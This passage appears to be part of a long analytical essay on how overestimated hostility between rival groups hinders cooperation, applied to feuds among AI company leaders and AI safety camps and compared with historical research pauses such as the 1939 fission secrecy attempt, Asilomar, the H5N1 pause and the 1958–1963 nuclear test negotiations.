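Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman whom Van Boven and colleagues interviewed, gave examples of both motives. In his first years in Congress, he dismissed climate change without looking into the science because "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." Gore was a Democrat, so Inglis was reacting to the other side. After he changed his mind, he spoke about climate change to fellow Republicans in Utah. Nobody asked a question in public, which he blamed on fear of a loud critic in the room, but people told him privately that something had to be done. If a group's members all stay silent for this reason, the group can oppose an agreement that most of them want.

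Participants also overestimated how partisan other people were. They expected Republicans to oppose Democratic policies (−0.82), but Republicans were close to neutral (−0.07). They expected Democrats to be neutral about Republican policies (−0.05), but Democrats mildly supported them (0.85).

How much partisanship explains about climate policy is open to dispute. Agreeing more than disagreeing is a low bar for belief. On the same scale from −3 to 3, Republicans' average belief was 0.67 in 2016, compared with 1.88 for Democrats. People who consider a danger real but modest have an honest reason to want weaker measures. Responding to the psychologist Elke Weber's commentary on the study, Van Boven and colleagues agreed with most of it and acknowledged the risk of oversimplifying the many psychological barriers to climate policy.

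### Overestimating a rival's hostility

A group's decisions also depend on how hostile it thinks its rival is, and people are often wrong about that. In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) used seven experiments and one survey, with 4,282 participants in total, to examine how people think another group sees their own group's actions.

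In the first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule in a way that might disadvantage the other, such as by ending the other's control over the drawing of electoral districts. Some participants read that the other party was doing this to theirs and rated their dislike of it from 1 to 100. Others read that their own party was doing it and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it.

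The estimates were much too high. With an error of the size Lees and Cikara found, participants would have estimated a true average of 50 at about 82. Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong. Participants who read only about an unnamed "Party A" and "Party B" made nearly the same mistake, so it did not depend on their opinion of a particular party.

A later experiment found a smaller error among 536 people selected to match the national population in age, income and other respects. By the same calculation, they would estimate about 68 when the true figure was 50. People also overestimated how much members of their own party would dislike the other party's action, though by less. Part of the error therefore comes from a general belief that partisans are angrier than they are.

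Two other experiments limit how far the finding extends. In one, people accurately predicted the other side's reaction when a party helped that side at its own expense, such as by giving up control over electoral districts. In the other, which concerned rules that affected men and women differently, women overestimated men's resentment, but men's estimates of women's resentment were not clearly wrong, because men and women made similar guesses and the women were more upset. All these comparisons assume that people report their own feelings honestly. If people play down their anger, others' guesses about it are more accurate than they appear.

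Two companies that are only mildly hostile could start a race if each overestimates the other's hostility. Suppose each has an *h* of 0.1, so it would hold back if it had at least 78% trust in the other. If each believes that the other's *h* is 0.3, above the limit of 0.25, it expects the other to race whatever happens. Both then race, although they would have held back if each had known the other's true *h*.

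In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in answers to direct questions about dislike. They used a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed another 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other about equally, but each side thought the other's ill will was roughly twice as strong as it was.

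The error also appears outside American politics. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of Lees and Cikara's experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using political divisions that mattered locally, and got broadly the same results. That is reassuring, because when Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, only about half of the papers held up. However, Lees and Cikara helped to carry out the 26-country replication, so it wasn't fully independent.

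People who overestimated the other party's dislike were also more likely to think that it was obstructing a decision on purpose. To test whether the mistaken belief was a cause, Lees and Cikara asked 1,122 people to estimate the other party's reaction, then showed some of them the true average. Those people rated the other party as less deliberately obstructive than people who saw only their own estimates again, by about 4 points out of 100 (plausibly between half a point and nearly 8). Also telling people how their own party had reacted to the same kind of action had no measurable further effect.

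The correction worked better on people whose estimates had been more wrong, lowering the rating by about another 2.7 points for every additional 10 points of error. Correction also reduced suspicion in the replication in 26 countries. But when Lees and Cikara contacted their participants again a week later, they found no sign that the effect had lasted. About 73% responded, and the researchers think the follow-up was probably too small to detect a weak effect.

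Longer contact may do more than a single piece of information. In a dissertation, Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and White Britons, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. All six groups tended to overestimate how negatively the other side saw them, and people who had more positive contact with the other group were more accurate. Contact may have corrected their beliefs, but people who already expected a friendly reception may also have been more willing to seek contact.

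## Hostility between AI companies and between camps in AI safety

The leaders of the largest AI companies have been falling out with one another for a decade, and people who work on AI safety also quarrel among themselves. No known study measures how this hostility affects the chance of an AI safety agreement. The evidence consists of emails, court testimony, interviews and public arguments, and it is hard to interpret because most of these rivals also have conflicting interests. One way to separate the effect of hostility from the effect of conflicting interests is to ask whether a group would have accepted the same terms from someone it didn't dislike. If it would have refused them from anyone, hostility didn't block the agreement.

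### Companies founded out of distrust

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes this and other emails that became public when Musk sued OpenAI. The two men helped found OpenAI as a non-profit at the end of 2015. In February 2016, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Tom's Hardware, he also feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

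Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026, testifying that Google had all the money, computers and talent and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also traced OpenAI's founding to a personal insult, claiming that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026).

The emails show only what OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of their claims "absolute rubbish" and accused the founders of abusing DeepMind's openness. The founders dreaded what Google would do with the technology, so their fear resembles enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model more than simple dislike. Because of that fear, they created another competitor, which would also have to agree to any later slowdown.

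Distrust soon spread within OpenAI. In 2017 the founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that he might keep absolute control as AGI came closer, "despite current intent to the contrary". This is the commitment problem, since they doubted his future conduct even if he was sincere. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's later testimony that the founders thought no single person should control AGI and that Musk was a bad fit for the company. The first objection would have applied to anyone who asked for the same powers.

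Money also mattered. In a 2018 email quoted in WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He left the board that year, and Microsoft, which also wanted to compete with Google, later paid for the computers. The trial didn't establish how far profit drove the change. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers weren't yet trying to win a lawsuit.

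Anthropic came out of a split within OpenAI. Dario Amodei left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they gave safety as their reason. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima also describes years of fights over power and credit. It draws on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders, and these sources may not be impartial.

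One of these fights began in 2017, when an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies with one another, then with the US government, and eventually help bring about international coordination. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, starting with the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning.

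Other disputes were more personal. Amodei stayed at OpenAI in 2018 after Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei later kept Brockman off OpenAI's language models. When Altman asked him to stay in 2020, Amodei said he would report only to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

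That last condition suggests that personal hostility helped prevent a deal, although the deal was about jobs, not safety rules. The two sides also disagreed on substance. In a memo from his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei contrasted "market" companies, which do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, and he put OpenAI in the market group.

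### The feud between Altman and Amodei

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic has affected the pace of AI at least once. Anthropic trained its first chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. OpenAI had been considering a March 2023 release for a chat assistant. In a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, four people familiar with the matter said that rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November 2022, and that he ordered a competing product as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Anthropic's restraint did not slow OpenAI, which had heard only that a competitor was coming. But hostility may not explain the rush, because a rumour about Google might have had the same effect.

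The quarrel became public in February 2026, when Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI was planning. Altman called them "clearly dishonest". Fortune (2026) described the exchange as a change of tone, since OpenAI had previously avoided naming Anthropic and Anthropic had mostly talked about its own principles. At a summit in India that month, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood side by side but didn't join hands for a group photograph. Many people took this as a snub, though Altman told reporters he had been confused about what to do (Fortune, 2026).

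A memo that leaked in early March, after OpenAI had made its deal with the Defense Department, gave stronger evidence of hostility. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Amodei, writing to his staff, called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". Goldman asked how much the two companies could be expected to cooperate on safety when their leaders got along so badly.

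The defence contract doesn't show that hostility blocked cooperation. Each company would have had more bargaining power if both had refused the department's terms. But OpenAI would have had the same commercial reason to take the contract even if its leaders had admired Anthropic. The companies were also competing to sell shares to the public. Executives on both sides pressed their bankers for news of the other company's plans, and OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars.

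Amodei's memo does show a lack of trust. A leader who thinks his rival lies will give little weight to the rival's promise to slow down, even if he wishes the rival no harm.

The feud didn't prevent a public agreement in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the next nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed by early afternoon, and Hassabis endorsed the direction in the evening but said the details needed work. This came six months after the leaked memo and four months after Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI.

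Altman and Musk's written support for a plan with Amodei's name on it is evidence against a strong role for hostility. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate an opponent's proposal lower, should have made them reluctant to support it. In the assurance game used so far, a company refuses mutual restraint once it counts more than a quarter of its rival's gains as losses to itself. If the leaders meant what they wrote, and if their payoffs resemble those in the game, their hostility was below that level.

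The companies may not have meant their endorsements of the essay, which were easy to give. Berkowitz suggests that they may have seen endorsing it as the only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, since elections were weeks away and legislators were demanding action. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would look like a bid for favourable rules. But Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, a decision that could prove expensive and that took the company out of the contest to go public first.

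International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that the companies were still releasing products in early October. This doesn't show that they had gone back on their word, because a release reveals little about how fast a company is improving its most capable systems. One of the new products, Claude Haiku 5.5, was notable mainly for being cheaper to run than its predecessor. The feud could still matter when the companies negotiate the details, because hostile parties lose less by refusing to compromise.

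### Building carefully or not building at all

People who consider AI a threat to human survival disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides them into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build it anyway, so their own company or country should be first. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because it might be uncontrollable or give someone total power.

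Tegmark cited two public statements as evidence. In 2023, members of both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the first, which said that AI poses a risk of extinction. The second, in 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people could build it safely and the public wanted it. Tegmark invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign it, and none did. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding rules like those for medicines, which makers must prove safe before selling.

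Several people who replied rejected the division or thought it harmful. One worried that naming two sides would harden them and push people with more complicated views to choose. Another divided the camps by what they consider feasible, which implies that they share a goal but disagree about which plan is more likely to work. In this view, one group works on safety because it thinks the race is nearly impossible to stop, while the other tries to stop the race because it sees almost no chance of building AI safely under competition. A third group, uncertain about both, would support both kinds of work.

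Others gave reasons for not signing that were unrelated to the camps. An OpenAI employee argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and that a ban would drive development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. A signatory of the 2023 statement objected to making the decision depend on public opinion, since the public had once opposed seatbelt laws and the smallpox vaccine. A reader closer to Camp A complained that its opponents asked for a treaty broader than any existing one without explaining how rival governments would agree to it.

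In one of the hostile replies, a person called the uncertain third group "fake" and said that most people who claimed to belong to it supported racing. Another reader objected that some people do hold the view, even if others use it to hide their support for racing. Such accusations make compromise harder, because people have little reason to bargain with those they consider insincere.

The replies are a small and self-selected sample. Some readers agreed with Tegmark, and one had just signed the statement. Those who explained why they would not sign mostly objected to its terms or doubted that a ban would work, which doesn't suggest dislike of the other camp. The company heads' refusal to sign doesn't suggest hostility either. A prohibition would have ended work central to their business, so they would probably have refused even if an ally had proposed it.

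### Present harms and catastrophic risks

A second division separates researchers on AI safety, in the narrow sense of keeping very capable systems under control, from researchers on AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software and surveillance. The two fields compete for money and attention. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction diverts these resources from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

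Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics out of 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper and author by the share of safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who had written papers with whom. Among 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors from the same field.

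That figure probably overstates the separation, because the same papers determine both who is labelled a safety or ethics author and who is tied to whom. When two people write a safety paper together, both count more as safety authors. Someone with only pure safety papers can't have a joint paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers, even if they are on good terms. The random relabelling that Roytburg and Miller used as a check doesn't remove this problem.

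They also counted how many pairs of researchers a short chain of co-authors connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One from each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five links, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. The share of mixed pairs that are connected is 2.4 percentage points below the average for pairs within a field, and the gap is no longer statistically significant at seven links. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is 53% when field labels are assigned at random, so most of this concentration would exist in any network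 of the same shape.

The study measures joint work, not citations or dislike. Researchers with different training who attend different conferences seldom write together, even if they respect each other. Researchers in the two fields can also agree on policy without collaborating, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, citing broad support from both fields in 2023 for a research moratorium. Both groups stand to gain from limits on the same companies, whichever harm they fear more.

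### Punishing members who deal with the other side

Two leaders who don't dislike each other could still fail to agree because colleagues, investors or allies would punish them for holding back. Suppose this punishment, perhaps resignations or accusations of betrayal, lowers a leader's payoff by *c*. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is then worth 4 − *c* to the leader, while racing alone is still worth 3. If *c* is more than 1, the leader will race even when certain that the rival will hold back. If *c* is smaller, the leader will hold back only with more trust in the rival. The required probability that the rival will hold back rises from 2/3 to (2 + *c*)/3, which is 83% when *c* is 0.5.

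The evidence that this happens in AI is anecdotal. Tegmark reported that someone at a top AI company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. The OpenAI employee who opposed the statement replied that colleagues who signed would suffer no harm, and that as far as he knew, nobody had faced pushback for supporting an earlier California safety bill. Another reader suspected that potential signers also worried about how attitudes might change later.

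To address the fear, Tegmark suggested that employees could tell him privately, "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", with each choosing the number. Like the conditional pledges that Kalai and colleagues studied, such an offer protects whoever makes it from acting alone. Together, the offers would also show whether many employees privately held a view that each thought was rare.

Safety advocates also put pressure on their own side. *Hot take*, a forum post from about 2024, blames the movement's purism for splitting it into sects. One of its examples is a suggestion to blacklist whoever had decided to give OpenAI a $30 million grant. The post doesn't show that anyone lost a job or abandoned an agreement because of the suggestion.

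The post concludes that researchers who leave the leading companies on principle lose their influence. As evidence, it repeats a rumour that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, revolted over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI. The writer doubts that they would have revolted if he had still had ties to OpenAI. The writer also expected METR to do little to reduce catastrophic risk, but someone at Google DeepMind replied that METR had influenced them. A separate organisation can sometimes deal with several rivals more easily than they can deal with each other.

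The reaction of OpenAI's staff in 2023 is a better-documented case. After the board fired Altman, its directors briefly spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. A merger would have removed a competitor from the race, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. The board soon dropped the idea, for reasons that remain unclear, but according to the Reuters report the news infuriated many employees, who were still angry after Altman returned. Anyone proposing another merger would have to expect the same response.

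### Whether to treat AI developers as enemies

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, argues that hostility makes catastrophe more likely. Some campaigners consider hostility useful. The post distinguishes conflict, in which two sides may still look for a deal, from enmity, in which each believes the other wants to destroy it and they stop looking. It also argues that publicly saying two leaders hate each other can help make it true. Its main example is a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, told the US defence secretary that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

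Most of the replies defended some use of pressure and blame. One argument was that enmity is often one-sided, and that if a company already treats the public as an obstacle, people who don't notice will lose, so warning them helps. A second was that a company that can ignore its critics without consequence has no reason to negotiate with them. A third was that anger moves people to act when polite disagreement would not.

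A further objection was that officials and researchers make plans that assume the heads of AI companies can work together, so hiding any hostility between them to improve the mood leads to bad plans. The reader who raised this used Altman and Amodei as the example. Their agreement in September weakens the example, at least in public statements, but not the general point.

The most uncompromising reply compared AI developers to a scientist who performs deadly experiments on people without their consent, and argued that society restrains such a person rather than seeking a deal that benefits both sides. Another reader answered that one can condemn an act without calling the person evil. This reader warned that a developer called evil may decide he has nothing left to lose, and that others may stop trying to persuade him. A third thought such language was driving away AI researchers who might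 otherwise have changed their minds.

Pressure gives a company a reason to slow down only if slowing down would ease the pressure. The penalty that turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game fell only on a company that raced. Blame that lowers a company's payoff by 2 whether it races or holds back leaves the difference between the two payoffs unchanged. Campaigners who want restraint therefore have to make clear what would satisfy them, which is difficult if they have described the company's leaders as enemies regardless of what the company does.

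The events of September provide some evidence that pressure works. Public alarm and threats of legislation preceded the companies' change of tone, but so did alarming incidents with their own systems. Legislators can apply such pressure without hating anyone, and they can lift it in return if the companies change their conduct.

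## Rivals that agreed to pause, and rivals that could not

Scientists and governments have tried several times to hold back work they thought dangerous, even though rivals were free to continue. In 1939 physicists failed to keep a discovery about nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and some bird-flu experiments in 2012, and competing laboratories complied both times. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, began again in 1961 and agreed on a narrower ban in 1963.

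### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released new neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to keep the key measurements to themselves. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to piece together what followed.

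Only two groups were close to the decisive experiment. Enrico Fermi led one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard also worked, and Frédéric Joliot led the other in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that it might be wise not to publish, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi, who thought a bomb unlikely, told Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

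The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi considered publication a duty, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues, and they asked their journal to hold their papers. When the French report appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons each split releases.

At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Laboratories would still send papers to journals, which would delay printing but record the date, so that physicists who kept the pact would not lose credit for their discoveries. Meanwhile, physicists would share their results privately with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that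 a bomb was possible or that secrecy would work.

The French replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the release of neutrons. Szilard explained that the service had reported a different, harmless effect, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway. His group's estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April and prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Both countries began official research.

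Joliot believed in open science and thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. He also needed discoveries to win money for his research, and he expected the Germans to learn the results anyway. He could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep the pact. It was unprecedented, and as far as he knew, it had been proposed by two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart thinks Joliot might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to him.

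That last doubt is the problem of trust in an assurance game, and it gets worse with more players. Suppose a laboratory will hold back only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all five of its rivals will too. If it thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59% (0.9⁵), so it publishes. To hold back, it would need about 92% confidence in each rival.

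The plan failed even though compliance was easy to verify and each laboratory could have continued its experiments at full speed. A laboratory could break the pact only by publishing, which everyone would see.

Physicists adopted secrecy in stages. When war broke out in September 1939, those in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, still neutral, Szilard persuaded a few colleagues to hold back papers one at a time. Fermi lost his temper but then withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

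In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, promising to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject, without any help from the government. A similar scheme had failed a year earlier, but now German troops were overrunning France, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before. Rivals abroad had also stopped publishing, so Americans no longer risked losing a discovery to physicists in Paris. And because Breit worked through the editors, physicists at one laboratory didn't have to trust those at every other.

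### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared an altered strain might escape and spread disease. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to lead a study group. In July 1974 the group published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards.

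According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the letter asked for a temporary ban on only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, those involving animal tumour viruses or that might make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known.

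The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended, and after several days of argument they agreed on terms for resuming the work. The moratorium had lasted seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety rules for the laboratories it supported.

Competing laboratories may have complied partly because the request came from some of the people with the most to gain from racing ahead. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* lists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique, among the members of Berg's group, along with the prominent biologists David Baltimore and James Watson. A laboratory that received their letter had less reason to fear that the leaders would use the pause to extend their lead, whereas Joliot had to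 guess what Fermi would do.

Laboratories also gave up little by complying. The letter named particular experiments, so researchers could turn to others, and they could expect an early decision from the conference. Breaking the pause would have brought little benefit, because scientists gain from a discovery mainly by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Researchers would also have been the first people exposed to a harmful strain. As in Han and colleagues' model of careless developers, this personal risk gave each laboratory a reason to be careful whatever its rivals did.

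The historical record doesn't show how much each of these reasons mattered. The pause also didn't end competition for the rewards. In November 1974, halfway through the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique, and two years later Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech. Stanford could claim the technique without running any forbidden experiment, much as Szilard's plan would have let physicists record the dates of their discoveries without publishing them.

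### Bird-flu research, 2012 to 2013

The bird-flu virus H5N1 often kills the people it infects but rarely passes from one person to another. Two competing teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made new strains and tested whether they could spread among ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The teams hoped to learn how a pandemic might begin. Critics feared that a strain might escape or that terrorists might copy the work.

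In January 2012 these teams and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. They extended it so that governments could review the work's safety, and it lasted a year. It ended on 23 January 2013 with a letter from 40 researchers. According to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), they supported resuming work only in countries that had addressed the safety questions.

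The teams competed with each other, but their main disagreement was with their critics. Fouchier told reporters that everyone who signed the pause also signed the letter ending it, and that they all thought the benefits outweighed the risks (MDedge). So the people who wanted to do the research decided both when to stop and when to resume. An editorial in *Nature* replied that the debate had been too narrow to settle the matter. The argument continued after the pause, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *As work on lethal bird flu research resumes, debate continues* (2013).

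The pause also came after both teams had completed their best-known experiments, so it delayed the next ones but didn't threaten either team's claim to be first. Nobody set up inspections, but, as in 1974, a secret experiment would have been hard to publish.

Governments and funders had more control over the restart than the researchers did. The blog post *NIH Statement On Lifting Of The H5N1 Research Moratorium* (2013) pointed out that American laboratories could not resume at once because the NIH had not finished its rules. The US government later imposed its own pause, which did not require the researchers' consent. From October 2014 to December 2017, it withheld funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous.

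### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world feared the radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two did. McDonnell (2023) notes in *Working with the Adversary* that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and that the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower complained about the timing and went ahead with an enlarged series. In August he agreed to stop testing from the end of October.

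Both sides rushed to carry out more tests before the halt, and the Soviet Union conducted two more in early November. Eisenhower tolerated these because he hoped the Soviets would now stop. The halt was based on public statements rather than a treaty, while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

Other countries can readily detect a nuclear explosion in the air, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A few months later, data from new American tests seemed to show that the posts could do this only down to nearer 20 kilotons, so the United States wanted more inspections inside the Soviet Union.

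The new estimate was wrong. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures and suspected the Americans of looking for a way out of the talks. The Americans thought the Soviets were rejecting the data for political reasons while claiming scientific ones. Each side had some reason for its suspicion, and the secrecy kept them from finding out who was right.

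American officials also began to fear that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. In April 1961 US intelligence agencies judged this unlikely, because exposure would have damaged the Soviets politically, but the fear still weakened support for the halt. Relations had also worsened after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and then over the status of West Berlin. President Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961 and made no progress. Afterwards he told congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible for ending them. A government may therefore keep negotiating only to avoid blame.

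The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because inspections detect secret breaches and the Soviets had announced theirs in advance. Choosing the date probably helped the Soviets, because the first American series was hurried and its poor instruments limited what scientists learned. Over 1961 and 1962 the two countries tested more than 200 weapons.

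### Twenty inspections or three

The negotiators came close to a comprehensive nuclear test ban but could not agree on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on Soviet territory each year. In 1960 the United States asked for 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. In 1961 the Americans said they might accept 12, but by November the Soviets had withdrawn their offer. According to a chronology in Time, they said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

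In a letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev again accepted inspections, but only two or three a year. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four would be enough. Dean denied this, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev may well have thought he was meeting an American offer, and then heard that the United States wanted eight to ten. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

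A simple calculation shows how much the difference mattered. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the ambiguous tremors, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union hid five tests among these, and that inspectors picked tremors at random and always recognised the site of a test. The last column shows the result if American analysts had overestimated the number of tremors by a factor of two.

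| Inspections a year | Who would accept this number | Chance of catching a test among 100 tremors | Chance among 50 tremors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | United States, 1960 | 68% | 93% |
| 10 | United States, late 1962 | 42% | 69% |
| 5 | Kennedy's private limit, 1963 | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | Soviet Union | 14% | 28% |

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. By that standard, five inspections would be too few among 100 ambiguous tremors but enough among 50, and three would fall only slightly short. Overestimating the number of ambiguous tremors could therefore make a small disagreement look impossible to resolve. By 1962 better research had shown that there were fewer of them than the Americans had thought, which helps explain why they could demand fewer inspections.

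The calculation understates how hard inspection was. In 1959, one American scientist at the talks thought an inspection team had very little chance of finding proof, even in the right area. Intelligence about where to look would have raised the odds. Kennedy also needed the Senate's approval, and senators who wanted near certainty would not have accepted a number that only made cheating unattractive.

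Khrushchev had a reason to refuse more inspections even if he never meant to cheat. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this kind of obstacle.

### A treaty without the hard part

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge was the kind of first step that Osgood had recommended the year before.

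Khrushchev allowed the Soviet press to reprint the speech, and in July he signalled he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. The talks opened on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that had worried the Soviets.

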